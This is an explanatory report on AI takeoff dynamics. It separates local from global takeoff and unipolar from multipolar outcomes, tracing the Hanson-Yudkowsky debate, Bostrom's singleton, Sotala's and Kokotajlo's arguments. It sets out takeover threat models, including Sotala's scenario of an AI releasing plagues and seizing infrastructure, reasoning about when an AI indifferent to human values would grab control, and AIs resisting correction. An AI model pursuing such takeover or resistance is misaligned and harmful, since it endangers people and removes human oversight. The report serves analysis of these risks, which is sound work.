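# Local takeoff and unipolar outcome: how concentrated AI progress is, and who ends up in control

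## What do "local takeoff" and "unipolar outcome" mean?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and the changes this brings. A takeoff is *local* if one project's capabilities grow far faster than those of all others, and *global* if many projects advance together and none is far ahead. These terms describe how concentrated progress is, while *unipolar* and *multipolar* describe who ends up in control. An outcome is unipolar if one actor can lastingly overrule all others on what matters most, and multipolar if several actors hold power that none can override.

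Whether a takeoff is local or global is a separate question from whether its outcome is unipolar or multipolar, because a project can be far ahead in AI without ruling anything, and somebody can come to rule without ever having been ahead. Writers on AI have often treated the two distinctions as one. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a web catalogue of the field's definitions, lists "unipolar", "multipolar" and "decisive strategic advantage" among the words people use for roughly the contrast between local and global. The confusion is understandable, since the best-known story of a local takeoff ends with a single AI in charge of the world.

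### Takeoff, local and global

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training a model and running many copies of it both take a great deal of computing power, meaning specialised chips and the electricity they use. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without having trained it. Unlike chips, weights can be copied, so a thief can take them while the owner still has the original.

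An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress that comes from AI systems improving AI systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI that can do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. The improvements to AI might stay inside one laboratory or spread among hundreds.

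In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, asked why the most knowledgeable country doesn't pull further and further ahead of the rest if knowledge breeds more knowledge. His answer was that improvements spread to other countries. China was then growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia at about 3, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. The ancestors of humans did pull further and further ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic innovations never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. Whether a takeoff is local depends largely on whether one AI project's improvements spread to other projects or stay with the project that made them.

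He then sketched two extremes. In the "extremely local" one, there are few leading projects. They publish little and build their systems so differently that one can hardly use another's improvements. The first project to reach self-sustaining improvement turns a seven-day lead into a large technological gap. In the "extremely global" one, a great many projects have systems similar enough to trade code. Inventors earn more by selling an innovation than by keeping it to themselves, and nobody can solve 90 percent of a hard problem before somebody else can solve 88 percent of it.

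Locality is different from speed, though the two are easy to confuse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence (AI far beyond humanity's combined intellect). A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. This classification doesn't consider the number of projects involved. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008, thinks machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months, but doubts that one project will outrun the rest.

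Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, argues that someone who believes in a local takeoff must believe that a small team will find a big improvement in the architecture of its AI system. The team and the system would then find several more together and, within hours to months, become better than the entire rest of the world, including rival AI teams, at stealing resources or innovating. Hanson points out that it is not enough to believe that machines will become much smarter than people, or that a world full of smart machines will innovate much faster than ours does. His description also includes the AI "in effect" taking over the world, so using all of it to define a local takeoff would assume an answer to the question of who ends up in control.

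### Unipolar, multipolar and the singleton

The strictest term for a unipolar outcome is "singleton", which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He says this agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

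A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. It could contain an enormous variety of agents who pursue their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and go almost unnoticed in daily life. Bostrom also allows for singletons that arise without a winner, through agreement or converging values. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. He does not call them good or bad as a class, but he considers them riskier in one respect, because if a singleton goes wrong, its whole civilisation does too.

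Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added a second term, *decisive strategic advantage*, which means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor can have this advantage without using it, so having it does not by itself create a singleton. The advantage needed also depends on the rivals of the day. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than a threat of destruction, because the dominant party may have to be unassailable.

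Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, uses the term "Major Strategic Advantage" for enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, which is a lower bar than a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that wrecked civilisation and itself would have had a major strategic advantage without ever ruling anyone. Many of the worst fears about AI could therefore come true without a singleton or a decisive strategic advantage, and evidence that an AI could do enormous harm is weak evidence that it could govern.

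Scholars of international relations had been using "unipolar" for years, and they mean something weaker by it. According to *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition*, one of the few things they agree on is that polarity concerns the number of great powers. A unipolar world has only one. The world became unipolar when the Soviet Union fell in 1991, and Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, describe the result as a "one superpower world" without precedent in the modern era.

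In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Monteiro gives a unipolar system three features. Its states are equal in law, unlike those in an empire. It has exactly one great power, which faces no competitor. And it is anarchic, because the great power's superiority is incomplete and other states keep significant freedom of action. He writes that the United States had a military ten times as powerful as any other and accounted for close to half of the world's military spending. It was at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years after the Cold War, and eight other nuclear-armed states, including North Korea, could deter it.

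The United States of those years fell well short of having Bostrom's two powers. It could not allocate territory or levy taxes around the world, and it could not rule out the rise of a challenger. Monteiro adds that if a sole great power controlled the external behaviour of all other states, it would be a hegemon, the system would be hierarchical, and his theory would no longer apply. That is about the point at which the AI literature starts to call an outcome "unipolar". From here on, this report uses the word in that stronger sense, so an American century of the kind the 1990s seemed to promise would count as multipolar.

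### From a lead to control

Five things have to happen for a lead in AI capability to become lasting control.

1. The lead exists: one project is far ahead of the others.
2. The lead stays exclusive: no rival steals, copies or rediscovers what the project has.
3. The lead is large enough to prevail against everybody else.
4. Its holder uses it.
5. The result lasts.

A lead can be measured by the ideas that others lack or by the time a rival needs to catch up, and it can be large by one measure and small by the other. Yudkowsky's seven-day lead is short, but it becomes a huge lead in ability because the leader is improving so fast when the seven days begin.

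A leader can quietly lose exclusivity if someone steals the weights, an employee takes the key idea to a new job, or a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation). But Bostrom expects that an agency with a decisive lead could use its superiority to prevent others from catching up, at least in the technologies essential to its security. A leader that does this is already using its advantage, so the order of the list is partly for convenience.

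When a country or group with a lead does not take control, it is hard to tell whether the lead was too small or its holder chose not to use it. The usual example is the American monopoly on atomic weapons after 1945. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of Katja Grace's (2014) online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities in the first year and kept replenishing its small stock of bombs. On this view, it had a decisive strategic advantage and declined to use it. Another participant doubted that it had such an advantage. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, it had a good air force, and it might have responded to the loss of a few cities by sending its troops across the rest of Europe. Nobody tried it, so we cannot tell from the historical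 record which participant is right. The case is therefore poor evidence that holders of a decisive advantage refrain from using it, though it is often cited as such.

Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's argument that much of what keeps people from exploiting a decisive advantage does not apply to AI systems. For example, people are reluctant to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI without that reluctance might take the bet.

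The result may not last. The US atomic monopoly ended in 1949 with the first Soviet test. Bostrom thinks a future singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it head off every internal challenge. Those technologies do not yet exist in the required form, but the possibility of permanence explains why he gives the last step so much weight, since an advantage that rivals can wear down in a decade changes little.

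"Local takeoff" is a claim about the beginning of this list and "unipolar outcome" is a claim about its end. The first can happen without the second. Suppose a project already has its lead, and each of the four remaining steps has a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The project then gains lasting control with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. This figure shouldn't be taken seriously, partly because the inputs are made up and partly because the same facts affect several steps at once. For example, a bigger lead gives rivals less time to copy it and is also easier to win with. Yudkowsky gave an extreme example in which a simple trick gives its finder superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology within five seconds. No runner-up would find the trick in that time, and a singleton would follow almost whatever else was true. He called this version too extreme for even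 him to believe, but it shows that the first step could nearly guarantee the rest if using intelligence to build more intelligence had very high returns.

The list also describes only one way a single power could end up in control. A government or a coalition could gain control of many projects without having led any of them.

### Four combinations

Yudkowsky described an extremely local takeoff that ends in a singleton, and an extremely global one that ends in "a lot of trade and no global coordination". He added that these extremes differ along many dimensions, which might not correlate. If how local a takeoff is and how it ends can vary separately, there are four cases to consider, and it is easy to invent an example of each.

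| | Unipolar outcome | Multipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Local takeoff** | A laboratory's AI begins to improve itself and is years ahead by the spring. It disables every rival's data centres, and its owner's word is law from then on. | A company gets two years ahead of everyone. Before it acts, three governments steal the weights, and each runs its own copies. |
| **Global takeoff** | Five companies stay within weeks of one another. The state in which all five are based takes them over and can then overrule every other state for good. | Dozens of projects in ten countries trade improvements. All of them grow rich, and none can give the others orders. |

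A comment under *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes another route to something close to the lower left-hand cell. The commenter distinguishes "collective" takeoff, in which several systems advance without competing for the time being, from "multipolar" takeoff, in which they compete actively, and then considers what happens if many systems rise together but only one survives the competition. Readers can learn little about such an ending from a label that describes the start.

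### What to count

Whether the takeoff of the five companies in the table is local or global depends on what is counted. It is global by company, since none is far ahead of the other four, but local by state, because one country has all the leading projects. If AI systems are counted, the answer depends on whether the copies of a model, of which each company may run a million, are a million agents or one, which is debatable. Yudkowsky assumes in his local sketch that the system stays unified, with coherent goals, however much hardware it spreads onto, while in his global sketch any sufficiently large machine intelligence has to split into pieces with goals of their own.

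Historical comparisons have the same problem. In her reading group, Grace replied to the atomic example that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found the same route hard. The example of a superpower with a new weapon may therefore not apply to a firm.

From here on, this report judges whether a takeoff is local by comparing projects. A project is an organisation, or a group of organisations that pool their work, together with the AI systems it builds and runs. If the leading projects are all in one country, the takeoff is still global, and the country's lead over other countries has to be stated separately. Polarity is the number of actors at the highest level at which anyone can enforce a decision. An actor may be a state, a company, a coalition, a small group of people or an AI system that its makers no longer control. Rivalry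 below the highest level does not make an outcome multipolar, just as elections and competing firms do not make a country into several countries. Even a world government may not be the highest level. Bostrom notes that it would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

"Global" describes how progress is spread among AI projects, not how widely people benefit. Yudkowsky warned that even the most evenly shared takeoff could leave out biological humans, because new cognitive algorithms do not transfer to human brains and the machines would get better returns from investing in one another than in humans.

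## How did the two questions come to be joined, and who separated them?

The two questions came together in a blog debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. "Foom" was their word for an AI that very quickly improves its own abilities. Both men noticed more than once that getting far ahead and taking control are different things, but they kept arguing about them together, largely because the examples they started from contained both.

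### UberTool and its factors

Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary firm, UberTool Corp, which asks a venture capitalist for money. Sets of tools that help people improve the other tools in the set can get better together for a while. Such bursts usually run out quickly, and Hanson counts no more than three in all of human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool believes it has found the tools for another. It plans to sell some minor patents, keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until it can suddenly burst out and "take over the world".

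Hanson meant by this that the firm's costs would be so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. That is much less than lasting rule over everybody, since such a firm may still have to pay taxes and obey courts. But UberTool's plan runs continuously from secret growth to domination, and Hanson asked his readers what would make the whole plan believable. He asked no separate question for readers who found the growth plausible but the domination absurd.

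Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could become a set of tools for improving tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and videoconferencing. Hanson thought that if anyone could carry out UberTool's plan, this team could. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

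Engelbart's failure is evidence about growth, but not about what a team could do with a large lead in productivity, because his team never gained one. Even as evidence about growth it is imperfect, because the firm UberTool's plan depended on secrecy and Engelbart gave public demonstrations. Yudkowsky replied by asking how Engelbart differed from the two earlier cases in which a "world takeover" had succeeded, meaning the origin of life and the rise of human brains. Neither produced a single decision-maker, so he was using "takeover" in yet another sense.

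On 16 November Hanson asked the question in a more useful form. Suppose several firms compete to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. How much better will the best firm be than the second best, or than the average? *Friendliness Factors*, the post in which he answers, lists fifteen influences in no particular order. They can be sorted by what they affect:

| What the factor affects | Hanson's factors |
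|---|---|
| How far ahead the best competitor gets | Differences in resources; cumulative advantage (earlier wins help a firm to win again); number of competitors; effort before the result counts; lumpy design (quality depends on a few crucial choices) |
| Whether the others catch up or share the gains | Dependence on one another's inputs; information leaks; shared standards; legal barriers to sharing; antitrust; sharing deals, such as firms owning parts of each other |
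| Whether being better is enough to push the others out | Cheap chances to grab and defend something valuable; room for different niches; how much success depends on quality; network effects |

The factors in the first row affect whether a takeoff is local. Those in the other two rows mostly affect what happens to a lead afterwards, and can erase it. For example, a lumpy design may put one firm far ahead, and a leak may give everyone the same design months later. Hanson's reading of history relies on the second row. Our form of life seems to have wiped out all others on Earth, while the pioneers of farming and industry gained much less dominance. He attributes the difference mainly to information becoming leakier.

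With more competitors, the best project leads the second best by less but leads the average by more. Progress in a crowded field could therefore look local if we compare the leader with a typical project, but global if we compare it with the runner-up. The runner-up usually matters more for the question of control, because it is the project best placed to resist.

Yudkowsky objected to the title of Hanson's post, which he thought should have been "Local vs. Global Takeoff". Hanson had called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor severely dominate all the others, whereas Yudkowsky used the word for an AI's values and behaviour. He wrote that a mind more powerful than any other could be quite friendly if it "doesn't run around killing people or telling them what to do". Hanson apologised and reworded his sentence about unfriendly innovations.

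This exchange distinguished being far ahead from being hostile and, in part, from giving orders. But Yudkowsky then agreed with all of Hanson's factors for why one firm makes better lawnmowers, and added some that other people emphasise. One was "ambition", since competitors who do not want a superior position will probably not achieve one. This made the winner's desire for power one of the factors that explain its lead.

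### Growth and control in the posts that followed

Hanson expected brain emulations (computer programs that reproduce the workings of particular human brains) to arrive before other human-level AI. Shulman's guest post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, argued that even these could set off an intelligence explosion inside one project. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can put emulations to work on improving emulations. Shulman writes *s* for the project's stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years, *h* for its hardware and *e* for the number of emulated researchers that a unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

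ds/dt = h · e(s).

If efficiency *e* is proportional to knowledge *s*, so that *e* = *cs*, knowledge doubles every (ln 2)/(*hc*) years, and ten times the hardware *h* cuts the doubling time to a tenth. If *e* rises more slowly than *s*, knowledge grows more slowly than a steady doubling. If *e* rises as fast as *s*², then mathematically *s* becomes infinite in a finite time. Shulman concludes that a steady doubling requires a particular relation between knowledge and efficiency, and that a project which suddenly obtained much more hardware could see an explosion.

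The equation doesn't include rival projects, so it can describe a takeoff without showing whether the takeoff is local. Hanson objected that using an emulated researcher costs the leader whatever it could have earned by renting that researcher out, so the leader gets no discount, and anyone else with money can invest in research too. Miller added that a firm with a worse design could borrow all it needed if lenders expected it to be profitable in the long run. Shulman answered that the only project with a cost-effective design would get a far higher return on research than the others. He also argued that loans work only while lenders can enforce them, and nobody could force the winner of an intelligence explosion to repay. Within a few comments, the disagreement about returns on investment had come to depend on who would have power over whom.

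Shulman also expected governments to seize any such project they learned of and give it a large share of the nation's server farms. In that version, a state takes control before the explosion, and the state's power is one reason the explosion happens.

Hanson's *Total Tech Wars* replied to Shulman and to an example of Yudkowsky's in which the first state to run researchers on chips has a one-day lead. In the example, if advanced nanotechnology already exists, those researchers may be running a hundred thousand times faster than humans within an hour, and a million times faster an hour later. Hanson argued that people can frame any new technology as a total war, and that such a war exists as soon as a substantial group believes in it. He granted that a group might make the last breakthrough in emulation when computers were already cheap, and become enormously rich. If it thought it was in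 a total war, it might turn this wealth into an overwhelming military advantage, but he denied that emulation had to lead to this outcome. For Hanson, whether a large lead turned into control depended heavily on what people expected of one another.

Yudkowsky thought that whether one project could take control depended on how steeply the technology progressed. If progress is smooth enough, he wrote, no project can take everything, even if nobody shares. If it is somewhat steeper, the outcome depends on sharing. A project that keeps its improvements to itself pulls ahead as they compound, but if everybody shares, the leading project controls only a small part of the total. If progress has cliffs, or sudden large jumps, a project may share everything it has until one more discovery gives it the option of taking over the world. Expectations can be self-fulfilling only in the second case, where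 they determine whether anyone shares. He put nanotechnology in the second case and AI in the third. This is probably the best statement of the crux of the debate, but his claim about AI needed a separate argument, as Hanson immediately told him.

He was also confident that an AI indifferent to human values would use the option. In his example, the AI gets 10 units of value from sharing and trading and 1,000 from taking the universe. This comparison leaves out the risk of failure. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, an attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above 1 percent. For an AI that valued the universe at only 12, the chance would have to exceed 83 percent. So whether an AI with an advantage would use it depends on how much more it would gain by taking the universe than by trading, and on how sure it is of winning.

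*Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky's reply the next day, defined a "winner-take-all" technology as one that tends to give some local entity the option of becoming a singleton. He added that an entity with this option might not take it, which anticipates Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage by almost six years. Hanson replied that if the term now referred to the option, they needed other terms for the properties of the technology that might produce it. He was right, but his own 2017 description of a local takeoff has the same fault, because it includes an AI that in effect takes over the world.

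In the same post, Yudkowsky stated plainly that a singleton does not require a local takeoff. If minds could not improve themselves fast enough to take over, he wrote, he would try to get uploaded people (his word for emulations) to set up a central constitutional system under majority vote. He wanted a singleton of some kind because he expected independent powers to waste vast resources on defence and on racing one another into space. Hanson agreed that people might want one if they could choose it, but feared that creating it might take a war. A commenter was terrified of any government with absolute power, however people controlled it. Much of the strong feeling in this part of the debate was about how good or bad a singleton would be, which has no bearing on whether a takeoff will be local.

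Miller suggested in a comment that the two men were not disagreeing. Hanson was claiming that no group would dominate once emulations arrived, and Yudkowsky that one probably would after an intelligence explosion. Both could be right if many years separated the two events. The dispute remains, though, because Hanson also doubted the explosion. In *Stuck In Throat* he wrote that the hardest thing to believe was an AI whose abilities doubled in, say, an hour, a time so much shorter than the teams' lead times and reaction times. He did not dispute that if such an AI were coming and nobody could stop the others from building it, the only reasonable strategy would be to build a friendly one first. The two were closer than their language suggests on whether an enormous, sudden lead would bring control.

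In December they returned to growth and debated whether AI projects could use one another's improvements. Yudkowsky's *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* points out that the author of a chess program can get a database of games but cannot buy ready-made thought. Even two AIs that run the same code and look at the same apple will form their concepts of it in what amount to different languages, and translation is harder still between different designs. He therefore expected improvements to stay in the system that made them, at least until AIs became very sophisticated. Hanson's reply, *Shared AI Wins*, compares AI with technologies that began in many styles, such as steam-powered cars and mail in pneumatic tubes, before everyone settled on a few. He argued that researchers with a vision choose incompatible designs, but that commercial developers try much harder to match standards, and that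 loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share. Part of their disagreement was thus about whether AI at the start of a takeoff would resemble the designs Yudkowsky had seen at research conferences or the commercial products Hanson had in mind.

Neither argument has much to do with who would rule. If AI systems were compatible, one government might still own them all, and the builder of an incompatible system might be content to sell its services.

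### Bostrom's chain

By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating locality as a separate research problem. *New report*, his announcement of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, lists it as section 3.9, alongside questions such as how much intelligence a given amount of extra effort yields. In 2014, the fifth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* presented the link between a lead and a singleton in the form most people now know.

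Bostrom compares how long the takeoff lasts with how far the leading project is ahead of the next. If the takeoff lasts a few days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader will finish before the rival begins. If it lasts for decades, several projects can go through it at the same time. A leader that finishes alone may have a decisive strategic advantage, which it may use to form a singleton. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes that Bostrom thought local dynamics became relevant specifically in fast takeoffs, which leave little time to react.

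He did treat the steps of the argument separately. He devotes an earlier chapter to the speed of takeoff, and in chapter 5 he asks whether a project will gain a decisive advantage before he asks whether it would use that advantage to form a singleton. A later chapter covers multipolar outcomes. But in a takeoff of a few days, each step seems to follow from the last. Readers remembered that case, and "fast takeoff" became shorthand for the whole argument.

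### Taking the questions apart

Kaj Sotala separated the two questions in 2016 in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*. He argues that a hard takeoff, in which an AI quickly becomes far more intelligent than people and escapes their control, would be enough for it to gain a decisive strategic advantage rapidly, but isn't necessary for gaining one. He thinks earlier writers concentrated on hard takeoffs because an AI vastly better than humans at everything would obviously win, so they didn't have to ask what it needed to be good at. Sotala asks which abilities an AI would have to master, and how well, before its offence overcame humanity's defences.

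In Sotala's example, an AI becomes better at biological attack than humanity is at biological defence, and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues that decimate human society, then uses legally purchased drone factories to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned human facilities. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's observation that attackers tend to benefit from new technology before defenders do, and that a defender has to succeed every time. If attack is easier than defence, a fairly small edge in one crucial ability might be enough for the AI to succeed.

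How much ability the AI needs also depends on its goals. An AI that only aims to calculate digits of pi can accept almost any amount of destruction, while one that cares about the people now alive has to find a gentler and perhaps more difficult way. An AI that relies on human power stations cannot wreck them until it can run its own. But threatening it might make it strike anyway, if it expects to be destroyed otherwise.

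Sotala's argument seems to show that the chain of reasoning does not depend on speed, but it does less to separate a local takeoff from a unipolar outcome. His AI still has an ability that nobody can match, and his example includes no second AI of similar skill designing vaccines. In the passage Sotala quotes, Schneier thinks that society still mostly wins, because attackers cannot do enough damage to destroy it.

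Matthew Barnett compiled *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* by early 2020, after finding that people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff meant different things by those terms. He warns against counting Hanson among those who expect slow progress merely because Hanson rejected Yudkowsky's hard takeoff. He also includes Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. This definition doesn't depend on whether one firm or ten thousand produce the growth. The catalogue therefore separates speed from concentration, but it doesn't separate concentration from control, as its list of near-synonyms for "local" shows.

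In 2021, writers comparing stories of AI takeover began to list speed and polarity as separate variables, and the stories support treating them separately. In Andrew Critch's "flash economy", which is fast and multipolar, several AI systems become superintelligent within months, share their abilities, and agree to divide the Earth and the space above it among themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a gradual takeoff could still give one project a decisive advantage, which would be slow and unipolar. These comparisons define polarity as the number of AI systems that take over, so they leave out cases where a human government ends up ruling. They also do not record how concentrated progress was beforehand.

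*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021) supplies that missing variable. It describes part of a computer model in which each node is a disputed claim and each arrow shows how one claim affects the probability of another. One output is whether there will be an intelligence explosion. Another is whether capability will be distributed among many comparably powerful systems or concentrated in a few, once machines can do almost all economically relevant mental work. Both outputs are needed to distinguish the well-known views the paper summarises. According to that summary, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but only Yudkowsky expects concentrated capability, while Hanson expects no explosion but agrees with Christiano that capability will be distributed.

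The model has no direct arrow from takeoff speed to distribution, because progress could speed up for everyone alike. Suppose a follower needs a year to copy the leader's work, and AI then makes the leader's research ten times faster. If copying also becomes ten times faster, it takes about five weeks, and in that time the leader makes what used to be a year's progress. If copying still takes a year, the leader makes ten years' worth of progress in that time. The modellers expect something between these cases, since a takeoff would probably accelerate AI research more than the rest of society. They conclude that faster takeoffs make concentration more likely, but by a very uncertain amount.

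Readers of the 2008 debate would recognise other influences in the model. A sudden jump in ability favours concentration, because one project will presumably make it first. High fixed costs, secrecy and large gains from adding hardware also favour concentration, while AIs that can easily trade what they have learned favour distribution. These influences affect what happens by default. A separate part of the model covers the possibility that a government gathers most of the world's research into one project.

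They also count leading projects eliminating or absorbing the laggards as a cause of concentration. This makes concentration partly a question of control again, since a project that can eliminate its competitors already has a great deal of power over them. They expect elimination or absorption to be more likely in a race, or if the leader's AI resists correction. Either might lead a project to try, but it would also have to be far enough ahead to succeed.

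## How far ahead must one actor be to dominate the rest?

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a gradual takeoff. The argument depends on how large a lead the project would need, which Kokotajlo estimated at between about four months and three years. In January 2021, he retracted the argument's central step. His mistake is easy to make because people usually describe leads in AI in months.

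### From thirty years to a few months

Kokotajlo accepted Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that one project might still come to dominate. People who expect many powers to survive a takeoff often cite Christiano. They think many projects will share in continuous progress, the leader will always have rivals that are only slightly weaker, and coalitions will form against anyone who gets ahead.

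Kokotajlo compared the military strength of states in different years using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of about 1910. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state was at least that much stronger than the combined world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also thought that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. He concluded that one of them could have taken over the world if it had somehow pulled thirty years ahead of everybody else.

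If change is 10 times faster than in the industrial era, three years bring as much change as thirty years did then. If it is 100 times faster, 0.3 years, or less than four months, is enough. Technology projects often lead their competitors by that long. Kokotajlo therefore gave a chance of 30 percent or more that such a future would include a single project, or a single AI, able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He did not predict that it would use this ability, since a project that had made its AI safe might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

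The division assumes that the lead a project needs shrinks in exact proportion as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo offers little evidence for this. A thirty-year lead seems to have been too small to dominate for much of human history and large enough after industrialization, which fits his assumption but would also fit many other assumptions.

### Public and hoarded ideas

Kokotajlo often heard the objection that a project could take over the world only if it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model in which each project discovers ideas, decides whether to publish or hoard them, and can use its own hoard plus everything anyone has published.

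A project can be ahead of every rival while producing only a small part of the world's progress. Suppose the world has published 1,000 ideas, and the leading project is keeping 60 more secret, the second project 50, and eight others 40 each. Together, the nine followers have far more secret ideas than the leader, but the leader can use 1,060 ideas and none of the others can use more than 1,050. If projects with more ideas also innovate faster, the gap grows.

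Hoarded ideas can get out through leaks, spies or sales. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to increase only a little, since the people and institutions would be much the same as today. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. On sales, he noted that DeepMind, an AI company, was losing about a billion dollars a year and surviving on its parent company's money.

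Christiano replied that a company that sells its technology can spend the revenue on more research, so a company that refuses to sell will fall behind. In an economy that is growing very fast, investors who could afford to fund the leading project one year may be too poor to do so a few years later. Kokotajlo came to accept much of this, but suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the whole booming economy to pay for a secretive project. A company might also sell the services of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

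Kokotajlo also considered a coalition of followers who pool their research and keep it from the leader. He thought such a coalition would be hard to form, and that a successful one would be another project that might gain a decisive advantage. This is reasonable if a project can be a group of organisations that pool their work, but then the "one project" that dominates could include many of the world's AI companies.

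In the future Kokotajlo sketched, the leading AI companies "go quiet" and hoard their discoveries. One of them has a one-year lead, which leaks and sales reduce to six months. Kokotajlo compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But at 10 to 100 times the industrial era's speed, six months correspond to only 5 to 50 years. At the slower end of that range, the lead would fall well short of the thirty years his argument requires.

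### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

The 2019 argument works only if a project that starts with a lead of 0.3 to 3 years keeps that lead throughout the takeoff. Kokotajlo had thought the lead would probably grow, because the leader adds to its hoard of ideas faster than its rivals add to theirs. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo (2021) explains that he had confused how many ideas ahead a project is with how long its rivals need to catch up. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a one-year lead requires being ahead by ten times as many ideas.

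The two measures differ even when every project hoards everything. Kokotajlo compares this case to two identical cars that accelerate one after the other on the on-ramp to a highway. The distance between them increases, but if one car entered the ramp three seconds ahead, it is still three seconds ahead on the highway. In his revised model, a project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. For a project that relies entirely on its own ideas *I*, this means

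dI/dt = r · I,

where *r* is the same for all projects. A leader with *I*₁ ideas is then ahead of a follower with *I*₂ by ln(*I*₁/*I*₂)/*r* years. Both numbers grow in the same proportion, so the lead in time never changes. If ideas double every year, a leader with 200 is one year ahead of a follower with 100. Three years later they have 1,600 and 800, and the leader is 800 ideas ahead but still only one year ahead.

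Real projects learn much from outside. Suppose the leader makes 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90 percent from public sources. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars, one ahead of the other, with a strong wind that pushes both equally and provides 90 percent of the lead car's acceleration. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but both are soon going so fast that the second car covers it in a moment.

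Suppose, with made-up numbers, that progress in the industrial era ran at 100 ideas a year, so a thirty-year lead was worth 3,000 ideas. An AI project starts one year, or 100 ideas, ahead of its rival, and progress then becomes 100 times faster. If both projects keep all their ideas secret and stay one year apart, the lead grows to 10,000 ideas. If the leader still has only 100 ideas that its rival lacks, the rival needs about four days to match it.

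In the case with the wind, if the speed-up takes ten years at a steady rate of growth, the leader gains about 21,500 new ideas in that time and discovers 2,150 of them itself. If the rival discovers and hoards nine ideas for every ten of the leader's, the leader ends up about 315 ideas ahead, a lead of about twelve days.

| | Ideas per year | Lead in ideas | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-year lead in the industrial era | 100 | 3,000 | 30 years |
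| AI project before the speed-up | 100 | 100 | 1 year |
| 100 times faster, both hoard everything | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 year |
| 100 times faster, 90 percent of ideas public | 10,000 | about 315 | about 12 days |
| 100 times faster, leader's hoard stays fixed | 10,000 | 100 | about 4 days |

To keep its one-year lead, the project would have to make its hoard 100 times larger. Kokotajlo concluded that if a leader produces only a small fraction of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as extending a lead from three years to thirty would have been in the twentieth century.

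If Kokotajlo is right that the necessary time shrinks in proportion to the speed-up, domination takes a fixed number of ideas, and the 3,000 that would have been enough in the industrial era would also be enough after the speed-up. A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", called his model "a bit janky", and hoped somebody could find data on whether the number of years needed has fallen as ideas per year have risen.

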